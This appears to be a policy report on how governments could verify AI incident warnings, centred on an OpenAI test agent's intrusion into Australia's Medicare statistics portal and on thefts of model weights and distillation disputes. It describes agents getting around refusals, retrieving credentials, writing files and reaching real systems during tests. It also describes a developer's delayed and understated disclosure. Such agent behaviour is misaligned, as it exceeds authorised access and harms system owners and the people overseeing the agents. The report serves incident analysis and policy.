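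Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. In their reading, such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Participants would write shared definitions and notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The reviews deserve more attention than they usually get. If experts from both countries compare what a sender said with what turned out to be true, a sender that gave false reassurance will have less credibility next time.

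Sceptics can point to the two lines Beijing and Washington already have, a hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008. Elmgren and Koh note that American calls on the hotline went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, and a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. Better evidence would not have prevented these failures, because they had nothing to do with whether the recipient would have believed the message. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping the AI channel in civilian hands and using it routinely, so that a call is an ordinary event. That might help in a technical emergency when relations are calm, but it is less likely to work during a political quarrel,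 when refusing to answer is a way of showing displeasure.

On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent made his proposal, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to an essay published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, competition may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies into line with their stated aims, but recent accidents have made communication more necessary.

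The two governments may also expect different kinds of talks. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing seemed to treat the talks mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington seemed to treat them as a specialised matter of security and risk. A diplomat with no engineer to consult could do little with a warning full of log files. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise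 action.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche fears that if the two sides lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, which would make disclosure less risky. But the evidence needed to settle a dispute about a serious accident, such as a company's test records or a copy of the agent, is likely to be sensitive, so the habit of sharing harmless material may not extend to it.

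Even governments that trust each other would have nothing to send through the channel if laboratories did not promptly report incidents to them. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan gives private companies no role. Gomez and colleagues found that these companies usually hold the first evidence of an incident.

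## An AI agent enters a foreign government's system: the Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on health spending under Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the intrusion about two months later and told Australia a month after that. The case resembles the invented warning about the power companies, and it is well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November.

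### From the intrusion to the announcement

OpenAI says the agent was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It ran on an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from the released papers, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), and nobody in Australia noticed.

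In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code, and OpenAI began reviewing its past training and test runs. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The email said that a model had got into the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The team had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information, passwords or access keys. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

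Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, told reporters that many of the messages it receives can be hoaxes. Staff opened OpenAI's email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They started testing its claims on Monday and confirmed on Tuesday that the flaw was real. That same day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email.

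Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

The delay was 83 days, using either American or Australian dates throughout. The usual figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, an American date, to 10 September, an Australian one.

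### What Australia could check

OpenAI's main claim was easy to verify. Its email named the affected statistics page and a particular report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw about a day after they began testing, without having to trust OpenAI. But most of the five days between the email and the confirmation passed before anyone began testing. A recipient has to decide that a claim is worth checking before it can verify it, and it is less likely to do so when the message arrives in an inbox that attracts hoaxes.

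The recipient could also verify the breach but had not detected it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

A flaw in a server doesn't prove that a particular agent used it or show what the agent did once inside, so investigators need the server's records. Their forensic work was still going on when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) appeared on 20 October. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but did not release the review's report or findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh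 Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The public can therefore compare the two sides' statements with each other, but not with the server's records. The last column of the table is this report's judgement.

| Claim | OpenAI's account | Australian ministers' account | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A model got in without an account or password | The agent got around refusals and reached non-public files | Australia, by testing the flaw and searching its logs |
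| Files written | 10 September: one small test file. 28 September: files saved on the server | 24 September: files written to an internal server | Australia, if the files or the logs survive |
| Credentials | 10 September: no evidence of access. 28 September: the model retrieved some | Nothing comparable in the announcement of 24 September | Australia in part, since it knows what the server held |
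| Individual records | None reached | No evidence that the agent reached any | Australia, since it knows which systems hold them |
| Purpose | Looking up public spending on medicines | Unintended, though Albanese assumed the research had a commercial purpose | OpenAI alone |
| Recurrence | Live internet access blocked in the affected research environments, with more monitoring | Portal closed and data moved | OpenAI alone, as regards its agents |

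The claim about written files caused the most confusion. OpenAI's first public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, so Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated Albanese's allegation as uncorroborated. But OpenAI had already admitted to a test file in its private email two weeks before that statement. Albanese may have been repeating what the company had told his officials. If so, both accounts come from the same source, and their agreement adds no evidence.

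*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) offered a more innocent explanation. It reported that archived copies of the site showed it admitting visitors as guests, without a login, and that the written files might be chart images that the portal produced for anyone who asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the publication it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither side had released the agent's logs. The article came out on 25 September, three days before OpenAI published a fuller account, which does not fit the innocent explanation well.

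OpenAI gave a fuller account in a public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. The private email had reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that the new detail about credentials might explain the government's alarm.

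OpenAI may have been honest on 10 September even though its account later changed. Its review was unfinished, and "no evidence" was perhaps all it could say. But OpenAI clearly wanted a calm reaction, so its reassurance deserved little weight. Its later admission deserved more because it went against that interest. From the day it confirmed the flaw, Australia would have been wise to treat every credential on the server as stolen, regardless of OpenAI's email.

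The government had only OpenAI's word for what the agent was for, what the company had kept, and whether another agent could do the same. A server log records what a visitor requested but not why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. Government staff had by then known about the flaw for a week.

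Australia could, however, make two of these claims matter less. It closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, so an agent returning by the same route would find nothing. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public, so it hardly matters whether OpenAI kept a copy, and passwords can be changed. But Australia could not make up for not knowing the agent's purpose by changing its own computers.

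### Why the silence lasted 83 days

OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. For about the first 54 days, it may have had nothing to report, because it had not looked. For at least the next 29 days, it knew and did not tell Australia. The Australian government could not tell the two periods apart, so silence was safe for OpenAI, as in Dye's exception to unravelling.

Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Marles met Altman earlier in September, while acting as prime minister, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the incident. Altman may not have known about it. Either way, Marles had no reason to read anything into the omission, since on almost any other day there would have been no incident to mention.

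Kwon gave the hearing a simpler reason for the delay, saying OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. This is compatible with Dye's argument, which holds even if the sender is hiding nothing. Waiting had no downside for the company at the time, so even a modest preference for a complete account was enough to keep it quiet. Yet after the extra weeks, the email was still wrong or incomplete about the credentials. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information" and would now notify those affected immediately.

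An organisation that hears nothing from OpenAI also can't tell whether there was no incident, whether the company has yet to find one, or whether it found one and judged it too minor to report. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department about its agents' activity. It told a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only on 24 September. The company explained that the activity at the institute had not met its thresholds for disclosure because the agents appeared to have reached only public data. OpenAI did not state those thresholds in its apology.

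A duty to report would remove some of this ambiguity. The rapid review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour (actions by an AI system that its operators did not intend) and cyber incidents involving agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date. The government also plans a dedicated regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

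A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have applied only to the last 29 days. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, a government would have to make companies search for incidents, which is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips.

The government can also ask the company, as WHO does about outbreaks. When Australian MPs questioned Anthropic at the same hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Such an answer is hard to verify because Australia can't see how thoroughly Anthropic searched. An agent that left few traces in Australia may also have left few recognisable ones in Anthropic's records.

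### Who noticed the other intrusions

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar events. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Gulf News, Anthropic itself discovered that its models had accessed three of the affected organisations, and Google announced in September that its Gemini model had entered several systems. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a case of its own. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

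Developers were the main source of this news. In the cases Anthropic found by reviewing its own tests, the company knew before the public did, and the affected organisations could best confirm what had happened by searching their own systems. Outsiders could do much less, partly because Anthropic did not name the organisations. A government that reads such an announcement learns that an incident occurred but not who was affected, and to check it, the government needs to know whether any of its own systems were involved.

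OpenAI has sent notices of this kind to more than 100 organisations. Each organisation can check its own notice if it is as precise as OpenAI's email to Services Australia, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the list of recipients is complete.

Outsiders can find some evidence of an AI agent's activity without the developer's records. On 23 September, the day Albanese spoke in New York, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published an analysis using only public internet records. It found that agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, an American statistics site, in May and June. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. Transluce's evidence did not cover the Medicare server, but Services Australia might have found something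 itself if it had known what to look for.

Once researchers can recognise a developer's agents from the outside, the developer has some reason to report an incident before they do. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about two weeks before Transluce published, but whether this incentive influenced the timing is unknown.

### How far the hazard was shared

The harm fell on Australia. The flaw was in an Australian server, the credentials were Australian, and neither endangered OpenAI's systems. OpenAI risked damage to its reputation, lost business in Australia and possibly a criminal case, but these risks came from the reaction to the incident. They gave the company a reason to want a mild reaction and did not align its interests with Australia's. In the cheap-talk model, the weight on the shared hazard was low and OpenAI's bias was towards understatement.

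The cause of the incident, an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around, is a more widely shared hazard. It is a problem for anyone with a website, and the New Mexico library and Data USA were also on the list. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its agents to obey limits, since customers won't pay for an agent that may get them sued. A statement such as "our agents are doing this, and here is how to recognise them" therefore concerns a hazard to both sides. The email of 10 September was mostly closer to "your server has a flaw", which concerns a hazard only to the recipient.

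This affected how soon Australia was warned more than whether it believed the warning. Australian staff could test the flaw whatever OpenAI's motives were. But a company whose own systems had been at risk would have had its own reason to alert the Australian government in August.

### The same email between rivals

OpenAI's email came from a company, not a state, and went to a close ally of that company's government. Both facts made the message easier to believe. The comparison with rivals that follows is this report's own reasoning.

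Australia had power over OpenAI, which sent the warning. Its parliament could question the company's executives, its police could investigate and its government could pass laws. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), ministers intended to pursue criminal charges if possible, and the company promised an Australian task force and a share of a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. A company that hopes to sell products and build data centres in a country loses a great deal if investigators catch it lying, so Australia had some reason to believe even the claims it couldn't check. A rival government has much less leverage over an American company, especially one that does no business in its territory.

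The alliance mattered even more, because it settled whether the intrusion was deliberate. Marles compared the agent to someone who climbs a low fence after getting no answer to a question, and stressed that nobody had asked it to. The government treated the intrusion as an accident caused by a careless company.

If the agent had instead entered a statistics server at a Chinese ministry, the ministry's engineers could have confirmed the flaw as quickly as the Australians did. They would have found that an American AI system had read internal files, taken credentials and left files behind, which is roughly what they would also expect from an American espionage operation. The more completely they confirmed the intrusion, the more alarmed they might have been, because they could not verify its purpose. A warning of this kind can therefore leave a rival more suspicious than before.

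The company might also find it harder to send the warning. A lawyer would probably tell it to consult the US government first, and some officials there might prefer that a rival's server stayed open. The ministry might hesitate to open a file of "supporting evidence" from an American laboratory. The technical briefing that finally gave Australian officials confidence in their understanding would have no obvious equivalent unless the new US-China channel puts engineers in touch.

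Even between rivals, the company could offer some evidence of purpose by handing over the instruction it gave the agent and the full record of what the agent did. The company could forge both, but the ministry could compare the record with its own server's log, request by request, and a forged record would have to match thousands of details. The company could still pair a genuine record with a false instruction, so the comparison would support its account without proving it. Handing over this material would also show a rival how the company trains and tests its models.

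The most useful evidence might come from the other victims. If an agent entered a Chinese ministry's system in the same weeks as an American university library's, looking for the same sort of statistics, the intrusion would look much more like an accident than espionage. China could check this against public records of the kind Transluce used, without relying on the company or on Washington. Showing that the hazard has affected both countries would therefore give China some evidence that the intrusion was not deliberate, and give both countries a reason to cooperate.

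### Kimi and Anthropic

In October 2026, Axios reported a case between actual rivals in which data moved in the other direction. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Kimi, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent represents one side of the dispute over copied American models and has an obvious interest in making Chinese models look unsafe to their users.

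China could find out whether it was true without relying on Bessent. Moonshot is within its jurisdiction, so the government can demand the company's records of what left its systems, ask whose data it was, and question the engineers. If the records exist, they should also show whether the model sent the data unprompted or somebody had connected it to Anthropic's service. The distinction matters because an accident with an AI system calls for a different response than a decision by people at a company. A developer might not report either to its own regulators, so a rival's tip could be useful even if the rival's motive was hostile.

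China would find it much harder to establish what happened to the data at Anthropic's end. Only Anthropic's records could show what arrived, who read it and whether the company kept it or passed it on, and China can't search them. Australia faced the same uncertainty about OpenAI, but the statistics were harmless and a stolen password can be replaced, whereas a government's secret is lost once a rival has read it. An assurance that Anthropic had deleted everything would therefore address China's main concern, but an American sender would give that assurance whether or not it was true.

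The hazard in Bessent's account was hardly shared, because China lost control of the data and the United States might have gained from it. This makes little difference to whether China should believe the leak happened, since it can check Moonshot's records. But it is almost decisive against believing the claim that nobody in America has used the data, and a Chinese official would be prudent to assume that somebody has.

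## Theft of a model's weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves traces mainly on the owner's computers. A foreign government warned of the theft therefore has much less to check than Australia had when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare site and left traces on a server that Australia controlled.

A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which for a leading model can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and escapes the developer's control. Ordinary customers send their requests to the developer's computers, where the company can refuse a request, record it or close the account. The developer can't do any of this to someone running a stolen copy, and can't switch the copy off. The thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and can also study it for weaknesses that remain in the original, which the developer's customers still rely on.

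The owner may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original intact. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Records of who opened the files and how much data left the network can reveal a theft, but only if somebody checks them. A laboratory that has reported no theft may simply not have looked, as with OpenAI before its review, and its government usually knows no more than the laboratory does.

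### The nearest confirmed case

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading closed model (one whose developer doesn't release them). This is only weak evidence that none has happened. Developers may have missed a theft, and one that noticed would have had commercial reasons to keep quiet, and perhaps government instructions to do so.

The nearest confirmed case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November the company said its inquiry had found that the first break-in affected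 "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. Even with help from a specialist security firm, Fireworks took almost five weeks after finding the break-in to announce that it involved models. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, adds that the company did not rule out finding more.

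Nobody has suggested that a state was behind the Fireworks breaches. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that wanted money. Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider trade in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. The group may not have been after the unfinished models, and it is unclear whether the intruders copied them or only opened the files. Customers have to rely on Fireworks to find out, much as a foreign government would have to rely on the owner of a stolen model.

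### A public leak and a silent theft

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March, about a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Anyone with enough disk space could download the files, run the models and compare their scores with those Meta had published. Researchers with an approved copy could compare it with the leaked one file by file. Foreign governments could therefore learn of the leak without a warning and confirm it without trusting Meta. They could also see that nobody had contained it, because copies kept circulating after Meta had some of the links removed.

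Something similar happened in January 2024, when a model of unknown origin appeared online and users noticed that it closely resembled the work of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an old model.

After a silent theft, a rival state has no public copy of the weights to download and check. The owner can offer its logs, but it could have edited them, and it won't want to share them with a rival because they show where it keeps its weights, how it watches its network and what it failed to notice. Even a genuine log may show only that a large amount of data left the building, not who has it now. The rival also can't test how dangerous the stolen model is unless the owner gives it access, and if the owner handed over the weights for testing, it would lose control of them a second time.

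Containment is as hard to verify here as it was for the agent in the power companies' computers, because even a thief who confesses and wants to cooperate can't prove that no other copy exists.

The evidence improves if the thief uses the model openly. When two sets of weights are public, outsiders can compare them. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI did this with models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Alibaba, and reported a suspicious similarity. Huawei denied building its model on Alibaba's. That claim was disputed even though both models were public, so a private copy inside an intelligence service would be far harder to identify. Tools for proving a claim without revealing secrets might help, but an owner would still need to know that a theft had happened.

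### How long public proof took in the Ding case

The American prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how long a state can take to prove a theft of AI secrets in public, although the case did not concern weights. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026), Ding took information about the chips and networking equipment on which Google runs its AI.

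Prosecutors said the copying began in May 2022. Google grew suspicious in December 2023, and the authorities arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, as Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported. By the trial, prosecutors had added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government or its agents. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The conviction came almost 23 months after the arrest and about 44 months after the copying began.

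The jurors decided in only three hours. Most of the delay came from finding the theft, gathering the evidence and getting it to court. The prosecutors were also fortunate that Ding had uploaded the files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, so American investigators could examine both where the files came from and where they went. If the files had gone straight to a server in a rival country, investigators could have examined only where they came from.

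A guilty verdict is more convincing to a sceptical foreigner than a press statement because defence lawyers have tested the evidence, although Beijing would hardly treat an American court as neutral. But a government deciding this week whether to protect its banks can't wait 44 months for a verdict.

### Three thieves

Who has the copy also affects what a warning can achieve. Elmgren and Koh's proposed channel would cover theft by third parties but not theft clearly attributed to a state. The rest of the comparison is this report's own reasoning.

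Suppose first that the recipient's own intelligence service took the weights. Its government already knows about the theft, so it learns from the message only that the owner has noticed. The recipient would deny the theft whether or not it was guilty, so the sender learns nothing from a denial. The sender and recipient do not share the hazard, because the sender has lost an advantage and the recipient has gained one. Such a message is an accusation, and its effect depends mainly on what the sender threatens to do next, so theories of deterrence and bargaining fit it better than cheap-talk theory.

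The sender might add that the model is dangerous to run, perhaps because it sometimes disregards instructions in ways the developer can only partly control. That could be true and could matter to both states, but a sender who only wanted to stop the thief from using the model would say the same thing. The accusation of theft works more like a warning if a company or local agency in the rival state stole the weights without the leadership's knowledge. The government can then investigate at home with powers the sender lacks, and may welcome the chance.

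If a criminal or terrorist group has the weights, both states are in danger. The group could use the model to break into Chinese banks as easily as American ones. Elmgren and Koh give a similar example, in which weights stolen by non-state groups spread uncontrollably across global networks. The recipient can do a good deal to help by asking its data centres to look out for suspicious customers, since most groups would have to rent the expensive specialised chips that leading models need. The recipient may also be able to confirm part of the warning, especially if the group offers the model for sale.

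But the government receiving the warning might want a copy of the weights for itself. A warning that names the group and the server is precise enough to verify, but a rival could also use it to find the weights. The sender therefore has a reason to leave out the details that would make the warning believable. A nuclear accident like Chernobyl doesn't create this problem, because no government wants the fallout. A warning about criminals who have stolen weights may stay vague even when both governments fear the same group.

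When a third state steals the model, how much the recipient shares the hazard depends on its relations with that state. China would probably worry less than the United States about a stolen model in North Korea, and more about one in a country with which it has a border dispute. The sender may gain from a quarrel between the recipient and the thief, which gives the recipient a reason to doubt the warning. But the recipient may have better sources in that country than the sender has, and it can use them to check the warning without seeing the owner's logs.

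In the first days the owner often won't know who took the weights. Let *p* be the chance that the recipient of a warning took them, *B* the value of the recipient's help if somebody else did, and *L* the loss from showing a guilty recipient that the owner has noticed the theft. A warning is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* and *L* are equal, a warning is worthwhile whenever the recipient is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If *L* is three times *B*, it is worthwhile only when *p* is below a quarter. Since a rival with a capable intelligence service is an obvious suspect in any skilful theft, many owners and their governments would probably wait before warning it.

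### Whether open-weight models make the theft matter less

A stolen model adds to the danger only if it lets the thief do something they couldn't do before. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, have published the weights of capable models, and a criminal can download these and strip out their safeguards. If one of these models is about as good as the stolen one, the theft hurts the owner's business but adds little danger for anyone else.

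This argument is strong for a model that has been on sale for a year or two, but weak for a laboratory's newest model. Developers restrict a model or delay its release when they think it can do something dangerous that others can't, and those are the weights a thief would most want. Open-weight models may catch up later. The LLaMA leak, for example, mattered less after Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download in July 2023, about four months after the leak. But criminals can do a lot of harm in a few months if defenders have not prepared.

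The recipient can also judge the severity of a theft more easily when the theft matters less. If the developer already sells access to the stolen model, the recipient can probably test it as a customer and compare it with the free alternatives. If the developer has never released the model, the recipient has only the sender's description of what it can do, and a sender that wants help has a reason to exaggerate.

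Theft of a model's weights can add risk even when free alternatives exist. For example, a bank that has built its customer service on a closed model is exposed if a thief can search a copy of that model for weaknesses.

### Distillation

The US government spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of taking American models through distillation, which does not involve obtaining the weights. In distillation, a company puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The result is an imitation that is likely to be better at some tasks than others. The original developer can slow distillation by closing accounts, which would do nothing against a stolen copy. The developer also has a record of the questions and answers, because they pass through its servers, although the customers may have hidden their identities.

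In February OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo in April about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

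The advisory that three American agencies published on 8 September went further and described what each of six companies had allegedly done. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory accused DeepSeek of campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) by the middle of 2026. The agencies were more careful about Beijing's part, saying that the government probably knew of the campaigns but not that it ordered them.

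*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the July accusation by pointing out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. That is far too little time to train a leading model from scratch. The argument is not quite conclusive, because Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June and withdrawn it three days later, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training. But the timing does make it hard to believe that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. Shen also cites public posts by outside experts, who complained that the officials had given little evidence and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

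None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the September advisory. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the charges groundless, but added that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). These replies leave it unclear whether Beijing disputes that the companies did what the United States alleges or only that it was wrong.

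China could check the warning by demanding the companies' training data. American developers could publish their records of suspicious accounts, but that would show the people behind those accounts how they were detected. Neither side treats the matter as a common danger. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the advisory as describing a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which a rival has no reason to protect.

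The dispute may also make a later warning about stolen weights less clear. Kratsios called distillation "stealing", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". If Washington one day uses the same words to report an actual theft of weights, Chinese officials will have to work out whether it means a break-in or distillation. A foreign model's similarity to an American one won't show which occurred, because either could explain it.

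### What the owner has to report

A government can pass on a warning only if it hears about the theft. American trade secret law makes stealing weights a crime but does not require the victim to report it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but Gomez and colleagues point out that this requirement does not cover a theft of weights that has yet to cause harm. Even after a stolen copy hurts someone, the laboratory may not find out, because the victims may not know which model the attacker used.

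Gomez and colleagues found only one kind of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report even when no harm is confirmed: a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about theft. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, within five days.

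Gomez and colleagues base the case for reporting before harm on three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting damage. Theft of weights clearly meets the third, since the owner sees the loss and somebody else suffers the consequences. It usually also meets the first, because each new copy makes recovery less likely. Whether it meets the second depends on what the model can do and on what anyone can already download.

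A rule covering every model would produce many unimportant reports, and a government file on laboratories' security failures would itself be worth stealing. It would be more sensible to require reports only on a developer's most capable models and to let companies report confidentially while the facts are uncertain. Fireworks' experience suggests that a company that waits to report until it is sure may wait more than a month.

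### Security levels since 2024

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five levels of protection, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking services |
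| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought that the fifth level was not yet achievable and would need years of work and help from governments. Developers have since improved their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its most capable model, including limits on how much data could leave the systems holding its weights, but it did not claim it could stop the most determined state attackers. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

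Other changes have made weights harder to protect. More companies now store valuable models on behalf of others, as Fireworks does, so protecting a model depends on their security as well as its owner's. RAND described attackers partly by how many skilled people and how much money they had, and AI agents can now do some of those people's work. A criminal group in 2026 may therefore be more capable than RAND's third level assumed.

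If a laboratory can keep out nearly all criminals and somebody still copies its weights, the thief is probably a state. As more laboratories reach that level of security, a message to a rival about stolen weights will more often be an accusation.

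## A self-replicating AI system loose on the internet

Unlike a stolen model, which spreads only if somebody copies it, a self-replicating AI system as defined here copies itself to new machines, obtains the computing power to run there and resists removal. Computer worms, malicious programs that spread between machines without human help, have long been able to do much of this. But a worm is small and runs on almost any computer, while a capable AI model takes up far more space and usually needs specialised chips. These requirements have so far limited where a copy could run, and they give other states something to look for.

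### No confirmed case by December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a self-replicating AI system has spread outside a test. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, proposed ways to detect an escaped AI system from public evidence, but had no confirmed case to test them on. Limacher (2026), in *AI Worms*, knew of no AI worm outside a laboratory as of the end of July. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the evaluation group METR said it was not aware of AI agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

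The closest real events are the accidents described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and Anthropic's later disclosures. In one, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, but no model is publicly known to have copied itself.

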